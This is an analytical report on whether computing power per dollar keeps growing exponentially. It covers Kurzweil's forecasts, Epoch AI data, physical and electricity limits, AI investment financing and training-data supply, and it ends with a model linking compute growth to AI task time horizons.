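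Every series would show slower growth if it measured memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. In its earlier study, Epoch AI found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic. Prices were also rising, so bandwidth per dollar grew even more slowly. Work that spends most of its time waiting for memory has therefore gained less per dollar.

The measured trend also depends on which purchases are counted. Kurzweil plots the best machine available, while Epoch AI averages over all the money spent on AI chips in each quarter. In late 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on a TPU v6e bought 3.6 trillion. The chip with the most computing power per dollar is often one of the less powerful ones. AMD's RX 7600, a $270 gaming card from 2023, gives about 50 percent more 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than the RTX 4090.

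### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defended the original double exponential. Its author argued that studies finding doubling times of two or three years cover a short period, so they capture only one paradigm, the graphics processor, as it flattens. The trend since 1900 had continued through every such flattening, and by 2023 it implied a doubling time of 0.93 years. Computing would become about 10 times cheaper by 2030 on an ordinary exponential, and about 1,000 times cheaper on the century-long trend. The author didn't know how a 1,000-fold gain could happen, but would not bet against a curve that had held for 123 years.

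In the formula's dollars, the RX 7600 delivers 1.4 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, about 1/75 of what the formula predicts. The author's evidence that the curve still held was this card, added to Kurzweil's chart and described as on trend. The chart spans 21 powers of ten, so a 75-fold gap takes up less than a tenth of its height.

One commenter, an AI researcher who had previously designed chips, objected that improvement in price-performance was slowing rather than accelerating. A 100-fold improvement had taken six years from 1997, the next had taken nine, and the one after that eleven. Those intervals correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Other commenters asked what theory justified a double exponential and pointed to the physical limits on shrinking transistors.

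The author replied that larger production runs and better manufacturing can lower prices even when chips stop getting faster. A commenter added that Nvidia's high margins left room for prices to fall about tenfold. The former chip designer answered that AMD, which made the card in the author's example, had little room to cut prices because it earned an operating profit of $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023.

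The author's table listed the RTX 4090 at 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is its 32-bit speed. A commenter pointed out that the card's matrix units perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the author had understated the card's 8-bit price-performance eightfold. The correction helps the case for growth in 2023, but the card is still below the curve by more than a factor of ten.

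Three years later, computing power per dollar is well behind the forecast. A 1,000-fold gain by 2030 required roughly a tenfold gain by 2026. The most favourable comparison, H100 to GB300 at the lowest precision, shows a gain of less than sixfold, and the others range from no gain to threefold.

### Steady, slowing or bending?

The growth-rate check described earlier gives different answers for different kinds of chip.

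| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 1.5 years (2000–2005) | 21 years (2015–2022) |
| Graphics processors, 32-bit | 2.1 years (2006–2015) | 3.7 years (2015–2022) |
| AI chips, weighted by bits | 1.7 years (2016–2025) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) |
| Kurzweil's best machines | 1.6 years (1939–2005) | 1.3 years (2005–2023) |

For ordinary processors, growth in computing power per dollar has slowed as it would on an S-curve, but the slowdown doesn't fit a logistic curve. On a logistic curve, the growth rates for 2000–2005 and 2005–2015 would put the ceiling at a level these processors passed around 2013. Modis would have been right to expect a slowdown but would have placed the ceiling too low, as he did with transistor counts. The claim that growth continues at a steady rate has failed for these processors and for 32-bit arithmetic on graphics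 chips.

AI chips are the best evidence for Kurzweil. Computing power per dollar rose 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives the same doubling time for the average dollar spent since 2023. These figures show no slowdown in exponential growth over the nine years.

The agreement is only approximate. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, and comparing the first and last quarters gives 2.1 years. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Three years of data with only one change of chip generation can't rule out a mild slowdown, and an S-curve far below its ceiling would also fit the data.

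For AI chips, the steady-rate claim holds in its weaker form. A doubling time of 1.7 years is shorter than the twentieth-century average of 2.1 years in Kurzweil's formula but longer than the 1.2 years the formula gives for 2000. Weighting by bits removes only part of the benefit of lower precision, because a multiplier's size shrinks faster than the number of bits. At a fixed 16 bits, the gain from P100 to GB300 is about 24-fold, or a doubling every two years.

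Only Kurzweil's own series supports the rising-rate claim, and the faster growth in that series depends on switching from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to 8-bit arithmetic. Even so, the series doubles every sixteen months, while his formula requires doubling every ten and a half months by 2026. New kinds of chip did offer more computation per dollar, which clearly supports the successor claim.

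## What limits do physics and electricity supply set?

Every operation a computer performs uses energy, so total computing can't exceed the operations per joule multiplied by the joules that power stations supply. Efficiency depends on chip design and ultimately on physics, while supply depends on how fast people can build power stations, cables and transformers. Digital chips of the present kind could probably become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, and at the recent rate of progress they would reach that level in about 2038. Electricity supply has no such fixed limit, but it is growing much more slowly than the computing power of AI chips.

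### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 drawing its full 700 watts performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules. That much energy could erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's bound.

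No practical chip could work at the bound, because heat can flip stored bits. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that protects the bit. That chance is one half with a barrier of kT ln 2 and about 4 in 10^18 with a barrier of 40 kT. A single multiplication also takes many switching steps, each of which uses energy.

### A nearer limit for present transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all digital chips. They added the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging the wires between them:

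energy per operation = QN + cLNV².

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. Each switch charges a wire of length L and capacitance c per metre, and V is the supply voltage. Leakage was left out after it was calculated to be negligible unless voltages became very low.

| Quantity | Today | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
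| Energy per switch | 10^−16 joules or more | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^−10 farads | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads |
| Wire per switch | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives the lowest number of switches. It needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at a time. Real chips need many more transistors to control the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as the multiplier alone would need.

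They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got an average limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the limit at about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's figure.

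Much of this gain depends on lowering the voltage, which has fallen little since the early 2000s because of leakage. Ho and colleagues cite research arguing that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. If so, their formula allows a little under a hundredfold improvement.

The gap to the limit also depends on the number format. Nvidia's Blackwell, at 1,200 watts, performs about 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves a 140-fold gap. At 4 bits the gap is about 560-fold, because the estimate assumes that going from 16 bits to 4 cuts energy use 16-fold, while Blackwell becomes only four times as fast. Low-precision arithmetic therefore has more room to improve than the 200-fold figure suggests.

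### How long the room lasts

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years, or until about 2038 counting from the H100's introduction in 2022. Two other Epoch AI studies give slower rates. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) used 28 percent a year, and an earlier study found that efficiency doubled every three years.

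| Yearly gain in efficiency | 40-fold room | 207-fold room | 1,000-fold room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 28% | 15 years | 22 years | 28 years |
| 26% (doubling every three years) | 16 years | 23 years | 30 years |

The dates run from 2033 to 2052. Data from whole data centres support the fastest rate. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt grows by about 43 percent a year. But efficiency at 16 bits rose by only about 21 percent a year from the H100 to Blackwell, so some of the recent progress may come from smaller number formats.

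Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in 2045. The limit rules this out for chips of the present kind. Even if each calculation were a 4-bit operation and chips had reached the limit, the $1,000 machine would draw 21 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At Landauer's bound, with one bit erased per calculation, the machine would still draw 290 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost about $250,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

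### Ways round the limit

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can compute while erasing very little. Kurzweil discussed this method in his 2005 book. The circuits must also recover the energy stored in their wires, which ordinary chips lose as heat. They can do this by changing the voltage gradually. If R is a wire's resistance, C its capacitance and t the time taken to charge it, the loss is roughly

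(RC/t) × CV².

Doubling the charging time halves the energy lost, but the circuit does half as much work per second, so the buyer needs twice as many chips. This raises the total cost as long as chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computing from their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning the hardware.

They also exclude optical connections and computing inside memory, both of which could reduce the energy spent on wiring. Eliminating that energy would raise the central estimate about fourfold, to 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, this would postpone the limit by only four years.

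### How much electricity is coming?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's November 2026 outlook projects about 1,000. Reaching that level would require growth of about 16 percent a year from 2025. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25 percent a year.

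If the IEA's projection means that AI's electricity use grows 25 percent a year, and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, AI computing can grow by about 75 percent a year (1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75). The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by 150 percent a year, twice that rate. Unless sales growth slows sharply before 2030, AI will use more electricity than the IEA expects.

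Equipment shortages make the second outcome harder to achieve. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that new transmission lines typically took about ten years and transformers up to two years. New power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

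Some developers plan to bypass the grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposed sites are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own power. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the projects there had begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, and it still has to buy scarce turbines.

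The first data center above one gigawatt is already running. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The estimates cover computing equipment but not cooling, and about 80 percent of such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

| Site | Operating in November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | 1,925 megawatts in 2028 |
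| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 1,531 megawatts in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 megawatts in 2028 |

If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by spring 2028. The largest planned site falls well short of that, and completing it would imply a doubling time of about 16 months. A larger project could still appear, since Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started.

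### Epoch AI's 2030 forecast, two years on

In its August 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would lead to a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the estimated total for OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI examined limits from power, chips, data and latency (the delay as signals pass through a network's layers in sequence). For power and chips, it projected 2030 supply from company plans and industry forecasts, estimated how much one developer could get, and calculated the largest run this would allow.

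| Constraint | Projected for 2030 | Largest training run, operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

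Epoch AI concluded that the 2 × 10^29 run was probably feasible and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. In 2025, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* again found that scaling was likely to continue, with runs of about 10^29 operations.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

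To see whether one company could get that much power, the study projected that American data centres would have about 90 gigawatts by 2030, including 30 for AI, up from 3 for AI at the end of 2023. The leading company might use 26 percent of those 30 gigawatts, or about 8, for one run.

Construction has run well ahead of this projection. The world had 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as a later Epoch AI study assumed, the American total was about 15 gigawatts, while the 2024 study's growth rate implied only about 6.5. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates use different methods and the later study put the American total at only about 5 gigawatts.

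The 2024 study expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle has passed 1 gigawatt about four years early. Including cooling, it needs about 1.2 gigawatts, so a 6-gigawatt training run would take five such sites. A single site could reach 6 gigawatts in late 2028 if the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, or around the end of 2029 if it doubles every 16 months.

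The study probably overestimated how much of this capacity one training run could use, because it assumed that a company could devote up to 80 percent of its AI capacity to a single run. The later Epoch AI study found that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If a company used only a third of its capacity for one run, the 8 gigawatts would shrink to about 3. Building more capacity than forecast therefore doesn't guarantee a training run as large as forecast.

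### A ceiling that moves

The argument that power will soon stop growth depends on how slowly grids expand. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with about 50 gigawatts of planned capacity and describes electricity supply as barely keeping up. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than today's peak demand, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Powell argues in *The 100 GW Mirage* that the United States would struggle to add 100 gigawatts of always-available power in ten years, let alone five.

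The opposing case is that AI companies can afford new supply. An H100 cost roughly $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs, while a gas plant costs $900 per kilowatt, or about $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for H100s would add at most about 20 percent to the cost of the chips. It expected this to reach 40 percent by 2030, because computing power per dollar was improving faster than computing power per watt. The United States has also built gas plants quickly before, adding 250 gigawatts between 2000 and 2010. By December 2025, Ho and several colleagues at Epoch AI were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

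The second view fits the evidence better so far, since capacity has grown faster than the 2024 study projected. But paying more can't quickly shorten a five-year queue or supply turbines that haven't been built, so shortages can hold back growth for several years. The IEA similarly thinks bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely before 2030, and that investment may allow more of it afterwards.

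This is not the fixed ceiling of Modis's logistic curve. Suppose the ceiling M itself grows exponentially at a rate g, while use would grow at a faster rate a if nothing held it back. The logistic equation then leads to a steady penetration of

1 − g/a,

and use keeps growing at the rate g. For example, if AI's electricity use would grow by 50 percent a year without shortages and the supply available to it grows by 25 percent, use settles at 45 percent of the ceiling and then grows by 25 percent a year. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends to a gentler slope but never flattens. Someone who fitted an ordinary logistic curve during the bend would predict a plateau that never came.

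However, the supply available to AI can't grow by 25 percent a year indefinitely. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, growing by just under 3 percent a year. If data centres use 3 percent of the total in 2030 and their consumption keeps growing by 16 percent a year, they will use a tenth of it by about 2040 and all of it by about 2060. Long before then, they would have to take electricity from other users, or the world would have to build power stations much faster.

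Electricity also limits price-performance. If chips were free, $1,000 worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour could power a 228-watt computer for five years. At Ho and colleagues' limit, that computer would perform about 10^18 4-bit operations per second, roughly 1,300 times what $1,000 spent on an RTX 5090 buys now. Reaching that level would take about ten doublings, or 18 years at the recent pace for AI chips. Kurzweil's formula passes the same level by 2030.

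Growth in total computing will probably have to slow before then. If data centres eventually use ten times as much electricity as in 2025 and chips become 200 times as efficient, total computing can grow 2,000-fold. Growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in just over eight years. But if chip efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a 200-fold gain will take about 16 years, and total computing could grow by an average of only about 60 percent a year over that period.

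## Could training data or money run out first?

A shortage of money will probably slow the growth of AI computing before a shortage of text does. A few more years of growth at the present rate would take spending on chips and data centres to several percent of world output. Public human text could run short around 2028, but AI companies have partial substitutes for it. The best of these use a lot of computing power, so making up for part of the shortage would require more spending.

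### Spending times price-performance

The computing power that people buy in a year equals the money they spend multiplied by what each dollar buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Price-performance has grown by 49 percent a year, so spending must have grown by about 68 percent a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 57 percent of the growth and better chips for 43 percent.

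Those two rates cover slightly different periods. Quarterly sales data from Epoch AI, in constant 2025 dollars, allow a closer look.

| Period | Computing power sold | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q4 2023 (nine months) | × 4.0 | × 4.1 | × 0.98 |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | × 3.6 | × 2.5 | × 1.4 |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | × 2.8 | × 1.6 | × 1.8 |

Spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The 2023 surge in computing power came entirely from higher spending, since the average dollar bought slightly less computing at the end of the year than at the start. By 2025, better chips contributed more to the growth in computing power than extra money did, largely because buyers were switching to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

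The growth rate of spending fell as spending rose, which fits an S-curve. But three periods are too few to establish a trend, and spending on data centres sped up again in 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales of computing power have slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant. The slowdown may also reflect a lull before the next generation of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by July.

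### How large a share of the economy?

Spending is a better candidate for an S-curve than price-performance because its ceiling is roughly known. Spending on AI chips rose from a little over 0.01 percent of world output in early 2023 to about 0.2 percent by the end of 2025. That share can't keep growing by half or more every year, because the world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and power stations. In Britain, spending on railway building peaked at roughly 7 percent of national output in 1847 and then fell sharply.

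If spending levels off, Kurzweil's corrected model gives ordinary exponential growth instead of double exponential growth.

Besides chips, companies pay for buildings, cooling and power equipment, and they report all of this as capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, up from about $250 billion in 2024, which is growth of about 70 percent a year.

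The International Monetary Fund projects world output of about $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, so the four companies' capital spending is about 0.6 percent of world output. The fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.2 percent in 2027, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*. The next table assumes that this rate continues and ignores inflation, which would lengthen the times slightly.

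| Share of world output | Years from 2026, spending up 70% a year | Years from 2026, spending up 37% a year | Yearly spending on the faster path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.9 | $1.3 trillion |
| 2% | 2.4 | 4.3 | $2.7 trillion |
| 5% | 4.3 | 7.5 | $7.1 trillion |

The slower path comes from Fitzgerald's own expectation that the four will spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. Growth of 70 percent would take them to $1.24 trillion, so spending a trillion would mean the growth rate had almost halved.

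The four companies' spending is an imperfect measure of AI spending, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and other companies also build AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Starting from that figure makes each date on the faster path about eight months earlier.

Once spending reaches a stable share of output, it can grow only as fast as the economy. With price-performance still improving by 49 percent a year, the computing power sold would grow by about 54 percent a year (1.49 × 1.032 = 1.54). It would double every 19 months instead of every nine, and a tenfold increase would take more than five years instead of two and a half. On a logarithmic chart, the line would keep rising, but less steeply, as it does when electricity supply is the limit.

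The bend could be sharper if investors lose confidence. A one-time halving of spending would cancel 1.7 years of improvement in chips. Even then, the total computing in use could keep growing, because companies would be adding new chips to those they already had.

### The largest AI companies will feel it later

Leading AI companies have taken a growing share of the industry's computing power. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, allowing for better chips, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year. The company still used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably used less than half in total.

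This share also has a ceiling. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI itself greatly accelerates economic growth.

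According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and training compute about fivefold. Most of the difference comes from chips that provide 49 percent more compute per dollar each year, since 3.5 multiplied by 1.49 is 5.2. If the cost stopped growing, a developer's training compute would grow only by that 49 percent a year, plus whatever it gained by training for longer.

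### Can the companies pay for it?

For years, the large technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. Epoch AI compared the cash five of them generate with their spending on property and equipment. Since 2023, the cash has grown by about 23 percent a year and the spending by about 70 percent. If those trends continue, the spending will exceed the cash around the third quarter of 2026.

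Fitzgerald's figures for that quarter are in line with this and in some respects worse. Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. On Epoch AI's trends, the crossover would have come in early 2027 for Google and in the third quarter of that year for Meta. Google's result included a European Commission fine and a large payment for inventory, so that quarter alone exaggerates the problem. Over twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion in free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

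Large technology companies are borrowing to cover the gap. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from financially sound companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The technology companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

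The Bank also thinks that AI investment may be pushing up global interest rates. If so, the build-out is raising its own borrowing costs, which should slow it more as AI's share of investment grows.

Most AI revenue comes from two companies, and the total is still small compared with the investment. The Decoder reports that *The Information* counted close to $80 billion a year in revenue at 34 AI start-ups in mid-2026, with 89 percent going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two were spending over $30 billion a year more than they earned, mostly because of training costs.

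The $730 billion of capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years, so comparing all of it with $80 billion of revenue is unfair. Google says about 65 percent of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last longer. If the other companies spend in the same proportions and a data centre lasts 20 years, the equipment and buildings bought in 2026 will lose about $90 billion of value a year. Customers have to cover that loss as well as electricity, wages and interest. Purchases in 2027 will add a larger annual loss. If capital spending keeps growing by 70 percent a year, revenue has to grow at least that fast in the long run.

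### The case that revenue will catch up

So far, the revenue of the leading AI companies has grown much faster than that. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion a year in August 2025 to over $40 billion in August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following three months. Growth above 100 percent is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue.

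Costs have risen quickly too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That rate is close to $40 billion a year, which Anthropic could cover from sales, since its revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than its annualised revenue in August.

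Companies can borrow against revenue they don't yet have if lenders believe it will come. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme behind this debt when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for this one deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while lenders without the guarantee get 8.5 percent, partly because they are repaid last.

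Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, and prices and deliveries support this. The price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Microsoft lowered its spending forecast in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Buyers had money that they couldn't yet spend on computing. Wall Street analysts have also repeatedly underestimated how much buyers would spend. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

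But the Anthropic deal is also an example of what worries the Bank of England. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a major customer and owe up to $29 billion at the same time. The guarantee makes the debt cheaper by moving the risk to Broadcom, which depends on the same boom. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028, which could require around $700 billion at the price of the first deal. Lenders may well provide it, but that depends on revenue growth, which started from a small base and must eventually slow.

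### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of public text written by people. The 2024 revision multiplied the estimated number of web pages that search engines index by the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 500 trillion tokens. It then subtracted text too poor to be useful and allowed for models to read good text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

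"Will we run out of data?" projected that training datasets would reach the size of the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means training a small model on an unusually large amount of text so that it is cheaper to run.

Such dates can be estimated from the growth of training compute. The most efficient way to use more compute is to enlarge the model and its dataset in about the same proportion, so the dataset grows with the square root of compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, datasets grow 2.2-fold a year and reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2028. They reach that size around the start of 2031 if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and in about 2038 if it grows 54 percent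 a year.

A shortage of money would postpone the shortage of training text, so a forecaster who applies both limits in full counts part of the slowdown twice.

### Substitutes for human text

Training on the same text more than once raises the data limit but doesn't remove it. A team led by Niklas Muennighoff of the AI company Hugging Face found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, until they added almost nothing. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so developers can't count it a second time.

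Synthetic data, text that a model generates for training, can do more, but the outcome depends on where its information comes from. One method is to have a model rewrite existing text. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tested this for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A model trained ten times on the original text answered about 24 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered about 29 percent. Rewriting gets more out of each document but adds no new facts, so it also raises the limit on training data without removing it.

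Training on generated text that is neither based on a source nor checked can make models worse. Researchers showed in 2024 that when each model is trained only on the unfiltered output of the previous one, later models gradually lose information about rare cases. Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this, so training still depends on human text.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is different because checking the answers supplies new information. A model tries to solve a mathematics problem or write a program, a computer checks the result, and training reinforces the methods that worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on a competition mathematics exam from 16 to 71 percent, without any worked solutions from people. Developers can generate new problems almost without limit,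 so the supply of human text no longer constrains training in mathematics and much of programming.

It does not remove the limit for subjects where nobody can check an answer automatically, such as whether a business plan is sensible or a research question is worth pursuing. People can grade such answers, but their time is expensive and limited. In November 2026, METR found the same divide between checkable tasks and tasks that require judgment.

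Villalobos and colleagues suggested two other approaches that also raise the ceiling by an uncertain amount. The first is for models to transfer what they learn from fields with more data. Images and video account for much of the 20 quadrillion tokens at the upper end of the estimate in Epoch AI's 2030 study, though nobody knows how much a model can learn about law or chemistry from an hour of video. The second is to find training methods that let models learn more from each token. This makes the existing data last longer, but developers will run short again unless the methods keep improving.

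Synthetic data also takes computing power to produce. By the usual approximation, training on a token takes about six operations for each of the model's weights, and generating one takes about two. If a model of the same size writes all the training text, the total computation rises by a third. If developers keep only one in ten of the tokens it generates, the total more than quadruples. AI companies can use synthetic data to get around part of the data limit, but only while they can afford the extra computing.

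### What would a slowdown do to AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most direct estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They asked how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how efficiently algorithms use it. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

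dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here β measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms advance, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experiments and training keep the same shares of a company's computing power, both sources of progress slow in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving that growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

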